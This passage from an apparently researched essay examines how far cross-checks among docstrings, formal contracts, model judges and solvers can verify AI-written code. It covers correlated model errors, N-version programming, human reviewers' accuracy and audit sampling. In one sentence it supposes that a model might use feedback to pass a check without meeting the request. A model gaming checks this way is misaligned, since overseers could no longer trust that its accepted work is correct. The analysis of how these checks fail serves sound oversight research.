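If no program can meet P on all inputs and none can meet Q, both sides of the CLEVER statement are false for every f, so the statement holds no matter how much P and Q differ. Clover's version fails whenever one contract accepts a result that the other rejects.

### Agreement on 227 Texas rules

Amrollahi and colleagues studied agreement without a trusted formal version to compare against. They used 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 hunting and fishing rules from the Parks and Wildlife Code. For each rule, a language model wrote a logical formula, translated it back into English and then wrote a second formula from that English. The solver Z3 checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. The model did each translation in a separate call, without memory of the others, and all formulas for a set of rules used the same fixed vocabulary.

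If the formulas differed, a model acting as a diagnostician looked at the rule, both formulas and the English between them, and named the first translation that had gone wrong. The system repaired that step, repeated the later ones and compared the formulas again, for up to three rounds. These are the numbers of rules for which the two formulas agreed:

```
                                 before        after         after repair, with
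                                 repair        repair        Claude diagnosing
traffic, Claude Opus 4.6         67 of 150     128 (85%)     same
traffic, GPT-5.2                 92 of 150     124 (83%)     136 (91%)
wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6        48 of 77       66 (86%)     same
wildlife, GPT-5.2                51 of 76       60 (79%)      72 (95%)
```

When GPT-5.2 was the diagnostician, it blamed the first translation in 83% of the rounds on traffic rules and 97% of those on wildlife rules, and each time the system had to redo everything. Replacing only the diagnostician with Claude raised agreement and cut model calls per successful repair from 14.6 to 7.9 for traffic and from 26.4 to 6.1 for wildlife. Much of GPT-5.2's bias came from the prompt, which told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When told to consider all the steps together, it blamed the first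 translation for only 9% of the traffic rules and 16% of the wildlife rules.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more faithful formulas. When the diagnostician locates the error in the back-translation or the second formula, the repair keeps the first formula and changes the later versions to match it. This is correct if the first formula was right, but otherwise it produces agreement on the wrong meaning. Claude made such a diagnosis in about three quarters of its rounds on traffic rules and two thirds of those on wildlife rules.

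A dropped condition can survive the loop even without a repair. The rule here is again invented:

```
rule              A driver may pass on the right only if the road is clear
                  and wide enough.
first formula     passes on the right  ==>  the road is clear
back in English   A driver may pass on the right only if the road is clear.
second formula    passes on the right  ==>  the road is clear
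solver            equivalent
```

Only the first translation is wrong. The error gets through because the other two are accurate, whereas a second mistake might have made the formulas differ. The solver never receives the original rule, and the diagnostician receives it only after a disagreement. Clover's docstring-to-contract check is stronger here because it returns to the original text, so the error could pass only if the width condition were omitted a second time.

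To estimate how often agreement was misleading, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the classifier rated the rule and its back-translation as unrelated or contradictory. Across all the experiments, 16.2% of the rules with equivalent formulas had drifted, compared with 28.7% of the others. The rates already differed before any repair, at 15.1% and 24.1%.

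These figures are weak evidence. The general-purpose classifier tends to be misled by shared words, a particular problem with legal text. The researchers also counted only "unrelated" and "contradictory" ratings as drift because only those categories clearly separated the two groups, which favours finding a difference. If "strengthened" and "weakened" had also counted, the figures would have been about 49% and 54%. Those two ratings are unreliable here, since the back-translations are wordier than the statutes and can seem stricter even when they are faithful. But a dropped condition would most likely receive one of them, so the published measure would tend to miss it.

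The human evaluation is a better guide, though it is small. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's first formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed, and the other four each had a detail wrong. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about one time in five. None of the 25 formulas seriously distorted its rule, which suggests that the drift figures exaggerate the number of errors. The eight faithful formulas that failed also show that the loop often rejects good work because a later translation went wrong. In seven of the 11 failures, the researcher agreed with the system about which step had gone wrong.

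### What another check could find

Missing edge cases are the most promising target for further checks. GPT-5.4 repeated the error about digit keys when it had only the description, but the example tests in a later run exposed it. For the clinic, a generator designed to put repeated values into lists would soon produce `[540, 540]`. Someone would still have to decide that the answer should be true, but that is easy once they see the case.

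Searching for inputs on which a contract and its code differ can also reveal gaps in the docstring. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) generated contracts from docstrings and looked for inputs on which supposedly correct Python programs violated them. Six programs had such inputs, and none of their docstrings had excluded them. One program writes a number in binary between two copies of "db". It drops the first two characters of Python's binary string, which removes the "0b" prefix from positive numbers. For −3 the string is "-0b11", so the b remains and the program returns "dbb11db". The search finds a gap like this only if the contract and the code treat the forgotten input differently.

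Random testing has been less effective. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), it caught two of the seven faulty contracts that had passed a model judge.

Errors can also collect in a part of the contract that gets little checking. Wang and colleagues had two experts review 100 Lean contracts that their trained models had written and their automatic checks had accepted. The experts found ten faulty contracts, each missing a constraint in the precondition. The postconditions were all correct. The judge that assessed the specification had instructions to leave input constraints to the precondition, and only a few tests checked the precondition. A judge that compares the precondition with the description could catch many of these errors, because the description contains the missing information.

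When a description is ambiguous, writing a contract for each reading can show that someone has to choose between them. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to do this for all the admissible readings of 105 tasks, up to four per task. The benchmark's own contract was sound for 24 of these tasks, and Claude's list included an equivalent contract for nine of those 24. So the list can miss the intended reading, and even a complete list doesn't show which reading the user meant. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends writing small formal specifications where ambiguity is likely, which limits the number of questions someone has to settle.

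Some unstated requirements are standard enough to check without asking the user. The judge in the AuXSpec study rejected a program as too slow if it would take more than about ten million steps on the largest permitted input and a much faster method was known. That rule needs a limit on the size of the input. The clinic's program compares every entry with every other, which is fine for 40 appointments but takes a trillion comparisons for a million entries. The three artifacts don't indicate which size to expect.

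Faults in the surrounding software are often detectable without knowing what the user wants, because a crash or a memory error is wrong for almost any purpose. Running the compiled program on many inputs can expose a faulty runtime, and a separate proof checker can expose a faulty verifier. But a proof may also depend on a formal model of the machine. *Pre-QED* (2026) verifies programs against a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so the result holds in practice only if the model matches the real system. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that the bugs people found in CompCert, a verified compiler for C, were in its specification and in parts the proof did not cover. It recommends testing the compiler's description of assembly language against the actual hardware.

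A wrong or incomplete description is the hardest mistake for an automatic check to find. A check can detect an impossible requirement, such as returning the exact root of x³ + 2, or inputs that the description doesn't cover. But 9999 is a valid integer, and a program that wrongly treats it as a temperature is still consistent with its docstring and contract. To find the error, a checker would need the sensor's manual, a day of real readings or an answer from the user.

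## Do separate prompts or different models make the checks independent?

Agreement between two checks is evidence only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each judge whether contracts match their docstrings, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the contracts. If they fail on the same contracts, both are wrong on 10%, and the second model adds nothing.

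Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. With p for the error rate and ρ for the correlation between the errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the calculation is:

```
P(both wrong)  =  p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)          here p = 0.10

ρ         both wrong    both right    wrong, given that they agree
0            1.0%         81.0%                 1.2%
0.56         6.0%         86.0%                 6.6%
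1           10.0%         90.0%                10.0%
```

The value 0.56 comes from the 2026 measurement of three leading models described below. As the correlation rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

These figures are for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong answers always match. Two wrong contracts may differ, and comparing them then exposes an error. Both kinds of overlap can occur in Clover, where five of the six checks relied on GPT-4.

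### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

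Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

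The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, only about 126 inputs would have made two or more versions fail, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Versions written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. They shared 325 failures, when about two would be expected by chance.

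About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to calculate the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and both versions failed on all 37 of those inputs. Comparing the outputs would have revealed a disagreement on the other 194. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

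### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out how programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that inputs vary in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Then:

```
one version fails          average of θ(x)
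two versions both fail     average of θ(x)²  =  (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

If one programmer in ten fails on each input, two versions both fail 1% of the time. Suppose instead that 80% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while half of all programmers fail on each of the other 20%. The average failure rate is still 10%, but both versions now fail on 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%, of the inputs. This happens even though no programmer copied another and the two failures are independent on any particular input.

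Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions produced by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. This covariance is small if different inputs are hard for each method, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A second checker is therefore most useful if it tends to fail on different inputs from the first.

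### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the program was small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' working methods too casual. They said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that in their own study of six versions, only one pair of identical faults was among the 82 removed before acceptance.

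Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-version study had not tested for independence. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* reports an experiment that did, run by a NASA team that included one of the critics. The team tested 20 versions developed by a method much like the critics' own and also rejected independence.

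Voting still reduced failures. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a majority of three on about 0.004%, roughly a 17-fold improvement. The individual failure rates imply that independent failures would have given a more than 600-fold improvement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software requires.

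### The same specification, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

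The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the triangle is obtuse, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would be 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

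### How often do models make the same error?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of this agreement, but a shared error misleads a cross-check whatever its cause.

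More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that errors become more similar as models improve (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). In their tests, model judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of models that judge which of two responses is better. These are the results for 400 pairs of responses:

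```
                                    average     error          worth how many         majority
judges                              accuracy    correlation    independent judges     accuracy
5 small open models                   66%          0.20               2.8               70.5%
3 Gemini models                       87%          0.42               1.6               88.2%
GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5      92%          0.56               1.4               93.3%
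all 11 of these                       78%          0.19               3.8               91.5%
```

The fourth column is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges. By this measure, three leading models from three companies provide little more evidence than one. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair barely changed the correlation among the large ones, so that correlation isn't just due to some pairs being hard for every model.

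In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task closer to comparing a docstring with a back-translation. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right on 99.99%. Unanimity was still informative, since the best single judge was right on only 71.8% of all items. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so the results might be better on clearer sentences.

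People's errors were less alike. The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people.

For code, the most direct evidence comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Among the remaining programs, about two thirds of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This may be partly an artefact, because their overlap score rises with the number of tests and there were about twice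 as many edge-case tests.

In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but most of the other models were weaker, and Hossain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.07 between large and small models. The most reliable pair of models had a combined reliability of 97%, slightly below the 98% of the better model alone.

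None of these studies measured how often two models write the same wrong formal contract. That is the figure a cross-checking system most needs.

### Three ways to separate the checks

```
                             removes                           leaves in common
same model, fresh context    copying from another artifact     the model's own habits
different model              habits peculiar to one model      similar training data
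solver or executed tests     a model's errors in comparing     the contract or the

expected results
```

All three also leave the original description in common.

A fresh context mainly prevents copying. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests generated after faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests generated independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model assumed the faulty behaviour was intended and wrote a test that required it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most effective tests from correct code also tended to be misled most by buggy code.

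A model given a fresh context can still repeat its errors. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on two versions of each mortgage question, with different documents. Mistral was 3 times as likely to get one version wrong if it got the other wrong, GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely, and Gemini was 10.7 times as likely. Changing the prompt doesn't help much either. On the main dataset used by Hossain and colleagues, judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style.

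Using different models helps more than using separate prompts. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit that independent failures would give was achieved by a majority vote. The share was 27% with three programs from one model and 44% with programs from different models. Varying the prompting strategy raised it only from 41% to 44%.

Choosing a model from another company doesn't ensure different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between large models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Small models shared few errors with large ones, but they were wrong about a third of the time, so a system that required their approval would reject many correct programs.

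Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers to open-ended questions had in common. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs with the least in common shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as pairs with the most. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, though, so it is safer to measure joint errors directly on examples with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

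A second model can also help by being more accurate. This may be why claimcheck improved with Gemini as the judge and why Claude's diagnoses raised agreement on the Texas rules. Neither result shows that the models' errors were independent.

On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Voting results like this don't apply directly to cross-checking, where every check has to succeed. Adding a judge therefore can't let more wrong programs through, but it may catch few that the others missed and reject some correct ones.

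A solver's weaknesses differ most from a language model's. Dafny fails when it can't find a proof, which has little to do with misreading English, so by Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning its errors should rarely coincide with the model's. Earlier results fit this, since Dafny's comparison of contracts and the Codeforces tests each caught faulty contracts that a model judge had accepted.

Only the comparison is independent in this way. If both contracts contain the same mistake, as in the clinic example, Dafny still proves them equivalent. Tests have the same weakness, since their expected results can be wrong. Knight and Leveson's reference program supplied the right answer for a million inputs, which exposed faults that 200 tests had missed. Usually there is no such program, and someone has to work out the answers from the description. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting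 bugs* (2026) found that generated tests caught more faults when their expected results came from the description, but they remained unreliable and needed human review.

More testing may not find the shared faults either. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They suggest that testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

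Dependence on a shared description is the hardest kind to remove. Knight and Leveson mention two earlier attempts to remove it. One team had two independent formal specifications and checked mathematically that they were consistent before any programming began. Another experiment used three specifications in three languages, but one person wrote them all, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. The same objection applies when one model writes the docstring, the contract and the code from a single request.

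## How much human review can these checks replace?

Sun and colleagues want automatic checks because people cannot read all the code that models write. The checks can be useful without being perfect, since human reviewers make mistakes too. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how often reviewers make mistakes.

### Eighty-six programmers and 26 functions

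The participants were 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 short functions from HumanEval, each with its docstring and code. Each function had two postconditions, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written as Python assertions in an earlier study. One was correct, and the other rejected at least one right answer. Each participant judged whether ten assertions fitted their functions, and how completely. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

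Most assertions came with an English comment explaining them. The comment could be equivalent to the assertion, stricter, looser, or stricter in some cases and looser in others. In a fifth condition, the assertion had no comment.

```
                                   correct assertion    incorrect assertion
participants who judged it right         73.9%                 49.0%
average time when right                  103 s                 123 s
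average time when wrong                  108 s                  97 s
```

The programmers thus accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, and did so quickly. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in all four combinations, so it did not indicate who was right. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

The mean of the two accuracy rates is 61.5, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Claimcheck scored much higher on the same scale, 93.1 for Dafny contracts, although the tasks differ. Its faulty contracts had planted errors, while these assertions had errors that models made on their own. If half of the assertions that reach such a reviewer are correct, only 59% of those the reviewer accepts will be correct.

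The results behind these averages varied widely between functions. One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion kept the repeats from the first list, so for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it required `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For a function that matches brackets, 82% recognized the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

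Another function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, which is what the clinic wanted for its appointments. Kaufman and Murali open their paper with a model's assertion for this function that compares only unequal values, the same mistake as in the clinic's contract. In the experiment, 18% of participants recognized the function's incorrect assertion. A person who reads the clinic's contract may therefore be no more likely to catch the mistake than the six checks that passed it.

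Participants did no better overall with comments than without them, even when the comments matched the assertion exactly. They did significantly worse with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones. With these incomplete comments they were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment, and they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). Showing reviewers a back-translation in place of the contract carries the same risk, because the translator may drop a condition.

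Ten more developers thought aloud while judging five of the functions. They mostly compared the assertion's clauses with the docstring or the code, or followed the assertion's logic step by step. In 18 of the 29 cases where they called an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that it would handle badly, but in 14 of those they already suspected an error. A test generator searches for counterexamples even when an assertion looks right, which the developers seldom did.

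The experiment used short functions with a single assertion each, so larger programs may well be harder to review. Participants were also told to assume that the code was correct. They could therefore check the assertion against the code, which is unsafe when a model has written both.

The definition of "incorrect" also did not cover weak contracts. A postcondition for maxArray that required only that m occur in the array would have counted as correct, because it rejects no right answer. Participants tended to rate assertions as more complete when they could detect more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones, which seems too strong a conclusion for so small a correlation.

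### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of a program with a docstring and a contract has four questions to answer, and automatic checks help with some much more than others:

```
question                                    a check can                    a person still has to

does the code meet the contract?            prove it                       check what the proof assumes
is the contract strong enough?              find other outputs that        decide whether those outputs

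it permits                     are acceptable
does the contract match the description?    find most contradictions       settle the disputed cases

and some omissions
is the description what the user wants?     find cases worth asking        answer

about
```

A person has little reason to check by hand whether code meets its contract. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense along the way, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. In maxArray, a reviewer who trusts Dafny can skip the loop and its invariants and read only the docstring and the contract's three conditions. The reviewer still has to check that the proof doesn't rest on an `assume` statement or an inaccurate model of the surrounding software.

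Automatic tools may also be better than experts at finding weak contracts. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research describes a Dafny contract for finding the shared elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to contain no repeats, so an empty result would always satisfy it. A tool that tests contracts with altered outputs exposed the gap, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it. In the same evaluation, the tool found three wrong labels and two inconsistent contracts that human labelling had missed.

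A person still has to decide whether an output the contract allows is acceptable, but this takes much less work than reading the contract, because the tool can show them one input with two possible outputs.

A human reader adds less than one might hope by comparing the contract with the description. The developers who thought aloud matched clauses, much as a model judge does, and did best on assertions that allowed a direct match. Some noticed at once, for example, that an assertion lacked the condition that all inputs be integers. A person who repeats the judge's comparison may therefore catch the same errors as the judge. Reviewers' time is better spent on cases where a judge's verdict, a regenerated contract or a test result conflicts with the original.

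Only the user can answer the last question. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the result could be `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, with one copy of each number, or `[1, 3, 4]`, without any number that occurs twice. Each reading leads to a precise docstring, a strong contract and correct code.

### Full automation or a question for the user

Sun and colleagues predict that Clover, together with better models and better provers, will make it feasible to generate verified code fully automatically. They cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code and were more confident in it.

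Their appendix is more cautious. They write that if a model understands a text differently from a person, only human intervention can correct the difference. They add that their goal may require further breakthroughs, "additional human-in-the-loop steps", or both. This is compatible with their prediction if a person supplies the precise description and the machine does the rest, as the published version of the paper assumes. Writing that description still takes considerable work.

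Lahiri argues that a test suite can check code, but only the user can establish that a specification is right. *Intent Formalization* describes cross-checking docstrings, contracts and code as one useful signal, alongside tests with altered outputs and questions to the user. Since users have limited patience, Lahiri wants each question to settle as much as possible.

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, works this way. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, and the system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs. It then shows the user a test, asks whether the result is right, and discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, the system might ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep repeats.

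In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark tasks, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. These figures don't compare directly with those for the 86 programmers, because the developers judged code rather than assertions. Still, the shared-elements task suggests that TiCoder's questions may make some mistakes easier to notice. Nine in ten programmers overlooked a mistake about repeats when it was inside an assertion, whereas TiCoder's question shows the repeats explicitly.

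TiCoder's method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicate, nothing prompts TiCoder to ask whether the user wanted all copies removed. Monty, which asks the user about two rival postconditions, has the same limitation. To catch mistakes that all the artifacts share, a system would also have to ask about unusual inputs on which the candidates agree, such as a list with two equal appointments or a temperature of 9999. These questions would take more of the user's time, because most of them would only confirm that the candidates' shared behavior is correct.

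Others also don't claim full automation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Kleppmann, who wants proofs to replace human review of code, also expects defining the specification to become the hard part.

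None of these writers wants people to keep checking by hand whether code meets its contract, but they disagree about how often a person must confirm what the contract should specify.

### When most candidates are wrong

How far accepted code can be trusted also depends on the code submitted for checking. With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 75% of correct programs. The experiments found no false acceptances, but they were too small to rule out Clover accepting 1% of incorrect programs.

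On its first try at writing both contract and code from a docstring, GPT-4 succeeded on 24 of the 60 CloverBench programs, so 60% of the candidates were wrong. Harder tasks would produce a larger share. For every 10,000 candidates, the results would be:

```
candidates that    correct and    wrong and    accepted programs
are wrong          accepted       accepted     that are wrong
60%                  3,000           60               2%
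90%                    750           90              11%
99%                     75           99              57%
```

The checks are equally good in all three rows. In the last row, wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 99 to 1, so even if only a small share of the wrong ones pass, they outnumber the correct ones that pass.

If 99% of candidate programs are incorrect, Clover could accept only about one in 6,500 incorrect programs while keeping them to 2% of the programs it accepts. To show that it is this strict, Clover would have to check roughly 20,000 independent incorrect programs and accept none. CloverBench has 240 incorrect programs, and they are not independent.

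A human reader would be a poor backstop for Clover. If a programmer reviewed every program Clover accepts in the last row and did as well as the participants in the experiment, the share of wrong programs among those that remain would fall only from 57% to 48%, and the programmer would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones. This assumes, probably optimistically, that the errors Clover misses are no harder to see than the ones in the experiment.

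### Sampling until something passes

A natural way to use a checker is to let a model keep trying until a program passes. For a single task, allowing more attempts makes the system more likely to return a program, but it doesn't change the odds that the accepted program is wrong. If 99% of the model's candidates are wrong, the first one to pass is wrong 57% of the time, whether it was the third candidate or the three-hundredth.

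This matters when some tasks are beyond the model. Suppose that a model writes correct programs 40% of the time for 80 out of 100 tasks and never for the other 20. Clover accepts correct and incorrect programs at the same rates as before, and the attempts are independent:

```
attempts allowed    tasks with an        accepted programs
per task            accepted program     that are wrong
1                          25                   3%
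10                         80                   4%
100                        93                  15%
no limit                  100                  22%
```

With one attempt per task, the system returns few programs, but most are correct. Ten attempts are enough for nearly all feasible tasks. After that, almost every program the system adds is a wrong one for an impossible task. With no limit on attempts, all 20 impossible tasks eventually receive an accepted program.

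The number of attempts therefore helps distinguish feasible tasks from impossible ones. In this example, a feasible task needs about three attempts on average and an impossible one needs about a hundred. A system could stop after ten and pass the remaining tasks to a person, who would know that the model had failed ten times.

Clover's own sampling experiment is somewhat reassuring. GPT-4 made 20 attempts at each of 60 tasks, and for 19 tasks none was correct. Clover rejected all 380 attempts at those 19 tasks. If the attempts were independent, a false acceptance rate of 1% would have let about four through.

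A model may misread the request the same way on every attempt, or use feedback to pass the check without making the program match the request any better.

### Auditing the accepted programs

Instead of reading every accepted program, people can review a random sample. Let q be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and let c be the chance that a reviewer recognizes a wrong one. If reviewers examine n programs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that q is below 1% once n satisfies:

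```
(1 − 0.01 · c)^n  =  0.05

reviewer recognizes          programs to review
every error                         299
49% of errors                       610
10% of errors                  about 3,000
```

The 49% is the experiment's average, and the 10% is for the assertion about shared elements. The lower figure may be more realistic for an audit, because the checks have already removed the obvious errors.

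Participants spent an average of 134 seconds on each question, so 610 reviews would take about 23 hours, which is practical for an organization that generates code at scale. But participants also marked 26% of the correct assertions as wrong. At that rate, reviewers would raise about 160 false alarms in a sample of 610, and someone would have to resolve each one before concluding that the sample contained no errors. The best way to do this is to look for a concrete input on which the program gives a wrong answer. If reviewers confirm an error, the sample has to grow. Even with perfect reviewers, a sample with one error has to include 473 programs to support the same bound.

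The audit's result applies only to the mix of tasks it covered. Suppose that 60% of the candidates were wrong and the audit shows that at most 1% of the accepted programs are. Clover could still accept 0.5% of wrong programs. If the organization moves on to harder tasks where 99% of the candidates are wrong, up to 40% of the accepted programs could be wrong, even if the checks stay the same. The organization therefore needs a new audit when it takes on a new kind of task.

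An audit also finds only errors that its reviewers can recognize. A reviewer who compares the weather station's program with its docstring will approve it every time, so for this error c is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal it. The audit therefore needs someone who knows what the program is for, preferably with real data to run it on.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest recent use of AI-written proofs avoids most of these problems by proving a simple property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with a company called Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

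The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the entry points through which these tests call the libraries. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input below 64 megabytes. The proofs hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

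OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, describes a project that automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, for which Claude then wrote the proofs. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had, in effect, already chosen which functions to examine and how to call them. It is less clear who reviewed the converted specifications.

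The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof checker, or some 600,000 lines for a typical program. No person could review that much text, but Rocq checks it, so nobody needs to. The specifications are easier to review because they all require the same property. A reviewer could examine that general property and the conversion method once, then look at which functions each fuzz test calls. If there were instead 239 separate contracts for different purposes, a reviewer would have to compare each one with a description.

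OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs in the project that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A simple property leaves most of a program's behaviour unspecified. If maxArray returned the smallest element instead of the largest, it would still never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults as conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A reviewer of any of the 123 libraries therefore still has to check whether its results are correct.

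In one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. The standard existed long before the proof, and many programmers had already relied on it, which largely settles whether it describes what users want. Someone still has to check that the formal contract matches the standard, and the comparisons in Clover and claimcheck could help with that.

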